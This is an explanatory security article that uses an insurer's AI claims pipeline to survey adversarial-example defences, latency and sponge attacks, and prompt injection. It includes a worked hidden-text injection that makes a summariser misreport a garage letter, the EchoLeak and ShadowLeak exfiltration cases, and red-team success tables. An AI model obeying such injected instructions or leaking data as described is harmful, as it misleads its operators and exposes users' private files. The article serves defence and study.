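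In Tramèr's comparison, accuracy fell sharply as the budget grew. The CIFAR-10 classifier he used was right 85 per cent of the time with a budget of two steps, 59 per cent with ten and 44 per cent with 13. On ImageNet, hardened classifiers were right 55 per cent of the time with one step, 30 per cent with five and 5 per cent with 13.

Hardening a model against larger changes also reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs more. When Nasr and colleagues trained the file-type model on attacks that changed up to ten bytes, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99 to 97 per cent; with 15 bytes, it fell below 90 per cent. They did not pursue the method because even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users and an attacker could train substitute models in the same way.

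These results change the insurer's earlier calculation. Raff and colleagues assumed that a robust model errs no more often on attacks than on anything else. If it classifies only a share *b* of attacks correctly, the accuracy it can afford to lose on honest photographs is

*rpb* / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is again the share of attacks and *r* the relative cost of a successful one. With *p* = 1 per cent, *r* = 10 and *b* = 50 per cent, the insurer can afford to lose about 5 points, compared with nearly 9 on the earlier assumption.

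### A guarantee for very small changes

Tests can show only that known attacks fail. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that no sufficiently small change can alter the answer. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label has probability *p*, no change with a Euclidean size below

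*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, 90 per cent of the distribution lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

The formula comes from the worst case for the vote, in which a flat boundary separates the noisy copies that get the winning label from the rest. Moving the picture a distance *R* straight towards the boundary moves all the copies with it, and the winning label's share falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *R*/*σ*). The share reaches one half when *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). This simplified form assumes that all the remaining votes could go to one other label. If they are split among several, the safe distance may be larger.

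With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.64. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture, each value can move by

0.64 / √150,528 ≈ 0.00165,

or 0.42 of a brightness step. The certificate therefore does not cover an image file in which every value has changed by one step. An attacker could change a few values by much more and still be within the guarantee, but nothing obliges them to.

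Getting a larger guarantee is difficult. A standard deviation of 0.5 is already half the full brightness range, so adding more noise would hide the car. The operator also has to estimate *p* from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the operator can be 99.9 per cent confident that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives an *R* of about 1.23. That is still only 0.8 of a brightness step per value, and it takes 1,000 runs of the model. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* likewise concludes that certified changes are typically smaller than those people fail to notice, and that certificates take a lot of computation.

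The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same. If the model mislabels the original photograph, smoothing may certify the mistake.

### Attackers who ignore the budget

Adversarial training and smoothing both assume a limit on how much the attacker changes, but malware authors have no reason to stay within it. Nasr and colleagues trained versions of the file-type model to withstand changes of five, ten and 15 bytes, and in each case attacks that changed more bytes than that soon succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that adversarial training does not carry over from one kind of attack to another.

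Hardening a model doesn't help against a photograph of somebody else's wreck, or an image that shows a wreck only after scaling, because "beyond repair" is the right label for what the model receives. Robust accuracy also doesn't measure delays. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack can make a model do much more computation without changing its answer.

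Allen and colleagues argue that defences inside the model will be inadequate as AI systems gain autonomy, and that authenticated pipelines can give assurances that such defences cannot. One of the survey's editors, Ari Juels, co-invented props, so he has a stake in the argument. The file-type results support their criticism of model-level defences, but do not show that authenticated pipelines would do better.

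Hardening is most useful where something else keeps the attacker's changes small. For example, if a radiologist and a model read the same scan, an attacker has to stay close to the original because the radiologist would notice a large alteration. Hardening can also help against transferred photographs, which is why Chen, Carlini and Wagner recommended it.

The insurer has less to gain from hardening its model. Fraudsters can crop, relight or replace a photograph as they like, and an assessor who looks at the picture can catch a wrong label whether the change is large or small. The insurer should therefore spend first on camera checks and on reviewing a sample of payments. If it later builds its damage model on a public image encoder, and attacks made on that encoder transfer well to the model, it should consider hardening.

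## Limiting the computation one input can cause

An input that requires too much computation can delay other customers, even if the model resists every altered photograph. Suppose a one-page letter attached to a claim makes an insurer's language model write for 20 minutes. The summary may be accurate, but other customers' letters take longer to process because they share the same machine.

Operators usually defend against denial of service, an attack that makes a service unavailable, by capping the number and size of each sender's requests and keeping spare capacity. A latency attack gets past these limits because a single well-formed input of ordinary size makes the model do an unusual amount of computation. Gu and colleagues, who surveyed latency attacks, compare them to an older attack on ordinary software in which a short, carefully chosen string makes a text-matching program try an enormous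 number of possible matches.

A limit on requests per minute restricts the computation a sender can use only if each request takes a predictable time. The average number of requests in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by how long each one takes. A sender who makes ten requests a minute has one running on average if each takes six seconds, but 200 if each takes 20 minutes. Renting extra machines automatically would avoid delays when many requests are running, but the operator would have to pay for the machines. Kiribuchi and colleagues match these attacks to "cost harvesting", a technique in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

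### Measuring the extra work

The amplification factor compares a hostile input with ordinary ones:

amplification factor = *M*(hostile input) / median *M*(comparable ordinary inputs).

*M* can be time, energy or a count of some unit of work. Comparable inputs are the same size and run on the same model, settings and hardware. If a model summarizes an ordinary one-page letter in 200 tokens and a hostile one in 8,000, the amplification factor in tokens is 40. The factor in time may differ, because time also depends on memory and on what else the machine is doing.

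Gu and colleagues warn against several mistakes in measuring how much an attack increases computation. One is to choose the ordinary inputs for comparison by the quantity the attack aims to increase. A hostile letter that produced 8,000 tokens would seem to have a factor of 1 if it were compared only with other letters that also produced 8,000. Another mistake is to confuse this factor with output length divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. The ReasoningBomb attack reached 286.7 on that ratio, but produced only six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries.

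An attack can also increase delay by a large factor because the original delay was tiny. DeepSloth, like GateDrain, makes a small device send pictures to the cloud that it could have classified itself. The attack raised the average delay to about 11 milliseconds on two collections of pictures, which was about 22 times the original delay of 0.5 milliseconds on one and 1.5 times the original 7.4 milliseconds on the other.

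### Sponge examples and the models that resist them

In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known early demonstration, using inputs they called sponge examples because they soak up energy and time. According to the survey, sponge examples often made language models use about 30 times as much of both, and raised the response time of a commercial translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The six-second figure is more useful than the 6,000-fold increase because the original response time was so short.

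The effect on image models was much weaker. In a later study, te Lintelo and colleagues measured an increase in energy use of at most about 3 per cent on the image classifiers they tested, and could not reproduce the original results.

An ordinary image classifier performs nearly the same multiplications for every picture. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, call this amount of work "essentially input-independent". Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a hostile picture can remove those savings by producing fewer zeros. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip these multiplications.

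Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked spiking networks, whose units do work only when they send a signal. They increased the number of operations 1.5 to 2.6 times while leaving at least 98 per cent of the predictions unchanged. (They estimated the energy cost from published chip figures and did not measure it on a chip.)

An operator should therefore look for stages where the amount of work depends on the input's content. The insurer's language model is a much better target for a sponge attack than its damage classifier.

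### Candidate boxes in an object detector

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture. Many detectors first propose thousands of overlapping boxes, each with a confidence score, and then remove the duplicates by a procedure called non-maximum suppression (NMS). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Overload*, divide it into four steps:

1. Discard boxes with low confidence.
2. Sort the rest by confidence.
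3. Calculate how much each pair of boxes overlaps.
4. Delete the redundant boxes.

With *n* boxes, step 3 involves up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 100 boxes that is 4,950 pairs, and for 20,000 it is about 200 million. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) describes the main goal of these attacks as getting most boxes past the confidence test in step 1. The attacker does this by altering the pixels, and the boxes need not contain anything.

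*Overload* (2023), an earlier version of the same paper, reports tests on a Jetson NX, a small computer built for use inside devices. With one detector, more than 90 per cent of the altered images produced over 20,000 phantom objects, and processing took about 13 times as long as the usual 16.4 milliseconds. The time grew far less than the number of pairs of boxes, probably because the chip compares many pairs at once and the rest of the detector's work stayed the same. This detector could never propose more than 25,200 boxes, which also limited the attack.

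### Detector attacks under realistic settings

*Latency NMS Attacks* re-examined four published attacks of this kind using a framework called EVADE and concluded that "in their current form, NMS latency attacks are just fantasy". The attacks did not produce the claimed delays or transfer to other models.

The tests reported in the survey covered seven hardware platforms and 15 detectors from the YOLO family. An attack made for one version or size of YOLO failed on the others. Two of the attacks use a single pattern meant to work on any picture, but it failed on a different collection of pictures, even when both collections showed road scenes.

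The delay also depended on configuration. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 boxes to NMS and YOLOv8 at most 8,000, so on an ordinary processor an attack could delay YOLOv5 by two seconds but YOLOv8 by less than half a second. On a graphics processor, neither delay could exceed the 100 to 500 milliseconds that the researchers considered acceptable. They based these conclusions on timing NMS with artificial boxes, and did not run every attack on every machine. Still, the papers that introduced the attacks had not stated the most important settings, such as the confidence threshold and the maximum number of boxes, so readers could not use the papers' figures to predict the effect on another system.

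The verdict covers one stage in one family of detectors. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) targets cooperative perception, in which cars exchange sensor data by radio. Hostile messages made this process more than 90 times slower, to over three seconds per frame, and succeeded every time on a testbed of real vehicles. Jean-Philippe Monteuuis worked on both papers, so they are better read as findings about different stages than as conflicting results. An operator has to time each stage of its own system, with its own settings.

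### Phantom objects that accumulate in a tracker

A self-driving car also needs to know that the cyclist in one frame is the same cyclist as in the previous one. Software called a tracker keeps a pool of known objects, or tracks, and updates it with every frame:

1. It predicts where each track should now be.
2. It compares the tracks with the boxes from the detector.
3. It matches the pairs that fit best.
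4. It starts a new track for a box that matches nothing.
5. It keeps a track that found no box for a number of frames, in case the cyclist reappears from behind a lorry.

With *M* tracks and *N* boxes, step 2 takes about *M* × *N* comparisons. Suppose the detector passes on at most 500 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps a lost object's track for 30 frames. An attacker who creates 500 new phantoms in every frame can build up about 30 × 500 = 15,000 tracks. Each new frame then takes about 15,000 × 500 = 7.5 million comparisons, even though no frame has exceeded the cap.

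An attack named SlowTrack works this way, and also makes phantoms reappear before the tracker deletes them. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares the tracker to a supermarket checkout, where limiting how many customers arrive per minute does not help if some of them never leave the queue. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful computer from the same family as the one in the *Overload* tests, SlowTrack raised the average number of tracks in the pool from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and the tracker's processing time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds per frame. It also reduced a standard measure of tracking accuracy from 57.19 to 1.08, so the attack damaged integrity as well as availability.

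Some newer detectors don't need non-maximum suppression (NMS), but the tracker that processes their output is still vulnerable. *TrackFlood* (2026) describes an attack that floods the tracker without changing the detector's speed. According to the survey, a single pattern that changed pixels by at most eight brightness steps slowed the whole system by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47 with one common tracker, and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. With another tracker and changes of up to 32 steps, the slowdown reached a factor of 13.54 and every frame was late.

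### Tokens in a language model

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. It stops when it produces a special end token or reaches a limit set by the operator. An attacker tries to delay the end token so that the model runs more passes.

The survey describes NMTSloth, an attack that slows translation models by altering a single character or token. It increased running time on an ordinary processor by 85 to 3,153 per cent. Its developers also examined 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than a typical translation.

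Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, so an attacker can increase computation by lengthening that text as well as the answer. An attack called OverThink hides decoy puzzles in public web pages. A model that reads such a page to answer a user's question also works on the puzzles. Models have used up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens as a result, while still answering correctly. Whoever controls a parts supplier's website could try this on the insurer without sending it a request.

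Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, showed how to find costly prompts for a model that the attacker can only query. The search repeats four steps:

1. Start with a short list of numbers and expand it, using a fixed random matrix, into the kind of numerical representation that language models use for words.
2. Replace each part of the result with the nearest real token, which gives a prompt.
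3. Send the prompt and count the tokens in the answer.
4. Adjust the short list in whichever direction makes answers longer.

The attacker can use the length of the answer to guide the search, as attacks on image models use a confidence score, and a service can hardly hide that length. Working with the short list also keeps the search manageable, since a prompt of 100 tokens may correspond to more than 400,000 numbers.

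*ThinkTrap* found such prompts for several commercial services but measured the damage on the researchers' own server, which had 16 AI processors. Five hostile requests a minute increased response times up to 100-fold and cut the server's output to as little as 1 per cent of normal. In extreme cases the service failed completely. Commercial services often allow ten requests a minute, a limit that would not have prevented this attack.

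### How one user's long answer delays everybody else

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. They ran a language model on a server that handled 16 requests at a time, and made half to three-quarters of the requests hostile. Ordinary users waited only about 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for the first token of their answers, and later tokens arrived about 7 per cent more slowly.

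They credit continuous batching, a common way of running language models. The server generates many answers at once, one token at a time, and admits a waiting request as soon as another finishes. An endless answer occupies one of the 16 places, but short requests can still use the other 15.

The two results are probably compatible, because the protection depends on free memory. The server stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reread the whole text for every new token. Long answers fill this memory. Wang and colleagues assume there is enough of it when they argue for isolation, but the hostile prompts in the *ThinkTrap* experiments used it up.

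Wang and colleagues then designed an attack on the memory itself, called Fill and Squeeze. In the fill stage, the attacker sends prompts with long answers until the next request in the queue no longer fits. If the server admits requests strictly in order, shorter ones behind it have to wait too, even though they would fit. In the squeeze stage, the attacker adds small requests that push the server just over its limit. The server evicts a half-finished answer and later has to reload or recompute everything it had stored for it. The attacker pays for a few tokens each time, while the server may repeat thousands of tokens' worth of work.

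The attacker can't see how full the memory is, but can estimate it by sending small test requests and timing the tokens in the answers. Each new token takes slightly longer when the memory is fuller, no matter whose requests filled it. In tests on vLLM, a widely used serving program, the attack made other users wait 75 to 742 times as long for their first token. It also cost 30 to 40 per cent less than earlier attacks. Letting small requests overtake large ones would remove the blockage in the queue, but a steady stream of small requests could then delay a large one indefinitely.

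### When a slow stage makes a slow system

Suppose a stage normally takes a share *p* of the total time and an attack makes it *k* times slower. If the stages run one after another and nothing else changes, the total time grows by a factor of

1 − *p* + *pk*.

SlowTrack made the tracker take an average of 453.8 times as long to run, and the whole camera pipeline an average of 28.4 times as long. If only the tracker slowed down, and *p* is its normal share of the pipeline's running time, then 1 − *p* + 453.8*p* = 28.4, which gives *p* = 27.4 / 452.8, or about 6 per cent. This estimate is rough because both figures are averages over different tests, but it shows why the tracker's figure overstates the delay to the whole pipeline.

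The formula also shows how much amplification a system can tolerate. If the pipeline normally takes a time *T* and must finish within *D*, it misses the deadline only when

*k* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *p*.

If the tracker normally takes 6 per cent of the pipeline's total time (*p*) and the deadline is twice that total, the tracker would have to take almost 18 times as long as normal before the pipeline was late. If it normally took half the total time, taking three times as long would bring the pipeline to its deadline.

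Shared queues can turn a small increase in work into a long delay. In results from Gu and colleagues' survey, GateDrain causes this kind of delay in a shared cloud model.

| Attack | What it inflates | Growth in that quantity | Resulting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundswell | Candidate boxes in a detector | About 188-fold | 2.7-fold for the whole detection process |
| SlowTrack | Time spent in the tracker | 453.8-fold | 28.4-fold for the camera pipeline |
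| GateDrain | Requests reaching the cloud model | 2.16-fold | 10.46-fold for the slowest 1 per cent of other users' requests |

The GateDrain figure comes from a simulated service that was already near capacity. The simplest mathematical model of a queue gives a similar result. If a server is busy for a share *u* of the time and each job takes *s* seconds on average, a request spends *s*/(1 − *u*) seconds waiting and running. At 45 per cent busy, that is 1.8*s*. Multiplying the load by 2.16 makes the server 97 per cent busy, and the time rises to about 36*s*, roughly 20 times as long. The same attack would barely slow a service with more spare capacity.

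### Capping the work that enters a stage

An admission cap limits how many items enter a computationally intensive stage. It applies whether or not anybody recognises an attack, so an attacker cannot evade it by disguising the input, as they could with a detector of hostile pictures. However, legitimate inputs that exceed the cap also lose items.

An operator can pass only the 1,000 most confident boxes to NMS. A tracker needs a cap on its pool of tracks as well as on new boxes. Inside the tracker, *TrackShield* limits the numbers of tracks and boxes at each of three matching steps to the 99th percentile of the numbers seen in ordinary video. When the pool grows unusually, it also creates fewer tracks and deletes doubtful ones.

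*TrackShield* reports that, under the SlowTrack attack, the caps alone reduced the tracker's time from 139.90 to 12.62 milliseconds, and the full system reduced it to 6.27. The share of frames that took more than 50 milliseconds fell from 100 to 0.7 per cent. Neither the caps nor the full system restored the tracking accuracy lost to the attack. On ordinary video, the system lowered accuracy by about one point, but its most aggressive setting lowered it from 57.19 to 14.70. The paper reports no test against adaptive attacks, which have defeated most detectors of adversarial examples.

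The cap limits computation only in the stage that follows it. Under attack, another tracker, which compares the appearance of objects before matching them, took 10.94 seconds to process a frame. The appearance comparison, which runs before the cap applies, took 10.85 of those seconds.

A cap set at the 99th percentile will affect about one ordinary frame in 100, and those are the crowded frames, where missing a pedestrian is most dangerous. In *TrackFlood*, the cap that brought one system almost back to normal speed admitted only 42 per cent of the genuine detections. If the insurer capped a dent detector at 300 detections, it would undercount the dents on a hail-damaged car.

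### Capping what leaves a stage

A cap on results is easier to set, because most software has an option for it, but it often leaves the attacked stage unprotected. The YOLO software in the EVADE tests returns at most 300 detections by default. Lowering this limit to ten reduced the number of boxes returned under attack from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the normal count. But the software applies the limit only after NMS has compared all the candidates, so NMS does the same work at either setting. The cap does limit how many boxes the tracker receives in each frame, though phantoms can still accumulate over many frames.

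A language model, by contrast, does one step of work for each token it outputs, so a limit on the answer's length also limits the work of producing it, though not the work of reading the prompt. The limit also sets the largest possible amplification. If the insurer's summaries normally take 200 tokens and the limit is 8,000, an attacker can multiply the work of producing a summary by up to 40. If the insurer finds that almost no legitimate summary exceeds 600 tokens, it can lower the limit to 600 and the factor to 3.

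The software must enforce the limit, because asking the model to be brief may shorten ordinary answers but doesn't guarantee short ones. The limit also has to cover the whole task, because a model that calls other programs may produce many short answers in a row. One attack in the survey used altered descriptions of those programs to make the model generate more than 60,000 tokens, at up to 658 times the normal cost per query.

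Any limit will cut off the processing of some legitimate inputs, and the hardest cases will be affected most. A solicitor's letter may dispute 12 separate points, and a summary that stops after the eighth could lead the payment model to approve a claim it should have referred. The limit, meant to protect availability, would then have damaged integrity. The insurer can prevent this by marking every shortened summary as incomplete and sending the claim to an assessor. A fixed limit is harder to justify where nobody can say in advance how long a correct answer should be, as with a difficult reasoning problem.

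### Time limits and separate budgets

A time limit stops a job after a set period, whatever made it slow, so it can catch attacks that nobody foresaw. It has to cover the whole job, because each stage can finish within its own limit while the job as a whole runs late. The disadvantage is that late results are lost. When the YOLO software runs out of time, it abandons the remaining pictures in the batch. If a batch mixes pictures from several customers, one hostile picture could make the other customers lose their results. Processing pictures from unverified senders in separate batches would avoid this but would be somewhat slower.

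Limits on time and queue length may just change how a system fails. AESOP, an attack on chains of models, was tested by its developers against a system with batching, limited queues and confidence thresholds. The system could either process everything, and slow from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second, or keep its speed by discarding 96.7 per cent of its data.

An operator can isolate users from one another to limit how much one sender's long job slows down everyone else's. The per-user limits that slow down repeated queries can count tokens or processor seconds instead of requests, so that a 20-minute job uses up its sender's own allowance. The operator can also reserve part of the machine for verified customers, or run long jobs on separate servers so they don't fill the memory that short ones need.

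Bounded Escalation, a defence against GateDrain, gives each source a budget, reserves some capacity for authenticated users and gives them priority. An attacker with many false identities can still overload the capacity left for everyone else, so the designers also limited the total work from unverified sources. According to the survey, during such an attack this limit cut the delay for the slowest 1 per cent of honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But it raised the share of honest but unverified requests that the cloud model turned away from 2.8 to 52.1 per cent. The small model on the device answered those instead, which lowered overall accuracy from 89.7 to 85.5 per cent.

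### What happens when a result is late

The harm from a delay depends on what the system does without the result. In a driving simulator, the SlowTrack attack caused crashes in about 95 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for earlier attacks. If the car had stopped safely whenever its perception fell behind, many of those crashes might have been only delays, although stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous.

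The insurer's obvious fallback is to refer claims to an assessor, but assessors have queues too. If a hostile letter takes an assessor ten minutes, 50 letters take more than eight hours. The insurer should therefore cap the number of referrals one garage can cause in a day and hold that garage's surplus claims until someone has looked into them. It should never approve a payment because a check ran out of time, since an attacker could then get a claim paid just by slowing the check down.

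### Refusals as a denial of service

Attackers can also deny service without causing extra computation, by making a safety check reject honest people. Gu and colleagues describe Semantic-DoS, an attack on robots that follow spoken commands. The attacker plays a phrase of one to five tokens that sounds like a safety warning, and the robot halts to protect the people around it. The attack succeeded in up to 98.3 per cent of tests. A more sensitive safety response would presumably make the attack easier.

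Formal checks have the same weakness. Some systems accept only predictions that come with a robustness certificate and send the rest to a fallback. An attacker can trigger the fallback every time by submitting inputs that just miss certification.

An attacker can also slow down a filter that is itself a language model. In another attack from the survey, hostile text caused such a filter to produce long chains of reasoning, which took up to 148 times as long as usual. Several AI agents shared the filter, so one poisoned document could delay all of them. The operator must then either block text that the filter has not finished checking, which lets the attacker stop the service, or let it through, which gives the attacker a way around the filter.

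The amount an operator rejects after an alarm matters as much as the false-alarm rate. Suppose the insurer looks up a bumper's price on a supplier's website for 2,000 claims a week, and refuses any claim if the filter flags a document used to assess it. One suspicious sentence on the supplier's page would block all 2,000. If the insurer rejected only the page and used the last price it had checked, customers would notice nothing, and staff could investigate the supplier. Bans can also block too much. Anyone with a garage's stolen password could get the garage banned by sending hostile files from its account, so the insurer should suspend the login and offer the garage another way to submit claims.

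## Text inputs that carry instructions

A hostile letter can change both what the insurer's language model writes and how long it takes. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction in the letter as though the insurer had written it. The attacker can write that instruction in ordinary language and doesn't need to compute a gradient.

### Why a prompt has no separate place for data

Databases have a similar problem, but with a much better remedy. Suppose the insurer's website asks for a policy number and pastes whatever the customer types into a database command. Someone who types a number followed by their own command may get the database to run that command. Engineers call this SQL injection because the commands are written in SQL.

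The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the customer's text arrives separately to fill it. Whatever the text contains, the database only compares it with stored policy numbers.

A language model has no such slot. The insurer's software joins its own instructions and the letter into one prompt, the tokeniser converts the prompt into one sequence of integers, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to follow the text after some markers and only read the text after others. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model learns this distinction from examples, so it will get the distinction wrong on some inputs.

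David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that engineers who know SQL injection often assume prompt injection has an equivalent fix.

### From a letter to a wrong payment

In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the operator's instructions, for example by telling a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount. In an indirect one, the attacker puts the instruction in a web page, letter or tool result that the model reads while doing a task for somebody else.

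*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats direct and indirect attacks alike, since the mechanism is the same. They differ for an operator, because a login and a query limit restrain a user but not the author of a web page the model reads. Indirect attacks also seem harder to resist. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, though the two sets may not have been equally strong.

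Letters attached to an insurance claim are a route for indirect injection, even when the attacker is the customer who attached them, because the insurer's software sets the task. Suppose a customer claims for a broken bumper, but the garage's letter mentions that the bumper was cracked before the accident. The customer attaches a covering note with an extra line in white text on a white background.

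1. The software builds a prompt from the insurer's instruction to summarise all the letters, the garage's letter and the note.
2. The hidden line asks for a summary saying that an engineer has attributed all the damage to the accident, with no mention of earlier damage. The model writes that summary.
3. The payment model receives the label "repairable", the false summary and a clean claims history, and approves the payment.

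The file opened normally, the customer's login was valid, and the summary was well formed. The payment model's answer was reasonable for the input it received.

The customer could instead have lied openly by writing in the note that an engineer had inspected the car. A faithful summary would have attributed that statement to the customer and reported the garage's letter beside it. The injection let the customer control how the model reported the garage's letter.

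### A leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot

An injection can do more damage if the model can also search private files or send data out. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw of this kind to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked. The attacker sent one email to an employee whose company used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's messages and files. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email made Copilot put confidential details into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software contacted that address automatically, so the employee did not have to click on anything.

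Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections, a filter for outside links and a list of permitted sites, and the researchers got past all of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customers attacked this way, so EchoLeak is good evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not that criminals were exploiting it.

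Researchers demonstrated a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. The request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the logs of the victim's employer.

Reading email, searching files and displaying links were ordinary functions of Copilot. Combining them was dangerous because an outsider could then use an employee's access to the company.

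### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

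Anthropic reports several later tests in its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that September. In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker, whose results appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The Opus 5 results below are for the model with extended thinking, its reasoning mode.

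| Test | Model | Attempts | Did attackers adapt? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 13 models | 272,000 in total, by 464 people | Yes | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Gray Swan's fixed set, run by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1 or 15 | No | 0.2% with one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Same set | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 or 15 | No | 3.1% with one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
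| Coding, run by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | Yes, against earlier models | 13 of 40 scenarios; 4 with added safeguards |
| Operating a computer, run by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | Yes | 1 of 14 scenarios, with or without safeguards |
| Web browsing, run by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | Yes | 11 of 129 scenarios; none with safeguards |
| Indirect attacks, run by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Average per query | Automated attacker | 0.21% |
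| Gray Swan's tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | Not reported | 2.3% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | Not reported | 94.3% |

These percentages don't predict how often a deployed system will fail. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Anthropic, which made the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, competes with that model's developer. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

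Averages also hide how failures cluster. In the coding test, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the share of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67,

or about 27 of the 40. The actual number was 13, so some scenarios were much weaker than others. In the computer test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. An attacker who happened to face that scenario would have succeeded about once in 13 attempts, although the average was 0.54 per cent.

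A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Without added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45 per cent of attempts in the coding test but 29.7 per cent in the browsing test.

An operator has to know how many attempts the route allows before applying any of these figures. A customer of the insurer can send one or two letters per claim and waits days for a reply, so single-attempt rates are the better guide. Somebody who controls a supplier's website can change the page as often as they like, but gets no direct answer.

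The choice of model also matters. The tracker's best and worst results differ by a factor of about 40, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An insurer that switched to a cheaper model could raise its exposure without changing anything at the input boundary.

### Controls that make injection less likely

Marking untrusted text, training the model to rank instructions by source, and screening inputs with a classifier all reduce the share of injections that work, but none of them guarantees that any given injection will fail.

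Marking is the easiest defence to add. The software encloses the letter in tags or alters its text in a recognisable way, and the insurer instructs the model to treat marked text as material to read. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. David C says that Microsoft found such marking makes injection harder, but he gives no success rates for attacks or for ordinary tasks. Marking removes no functions, since the model still reads everything. But it works only if the model has learned to treat marked text differently, so it does not separate data from instructions the way a parameterised query does.

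Developers can train a model to put the operator's instructions before the user's and to give no authority to instructions in retrieved text. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this with an automated attacker that learns to write injections. OpenAI trains its models to resist these injections while still finishing the task. The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks for both training and testing, so an unrelated attacker might succeed more often.

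The variety of attacks used to train a model seems to matter more than their number. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on successful attacks from two tools. New attacks succeeded against the copy trained on 7,132 attacks in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with at most 11 for the copy trained on 4,282. The researchers think the larger collection was mostly rewordings of the same few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern.

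PIPETTE rewards an attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the model to check that each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers who kept adapting for about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. After training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86 per cent. This is encouraging because other hardened models can learn to abandon the task whenever a document looks suspicious.

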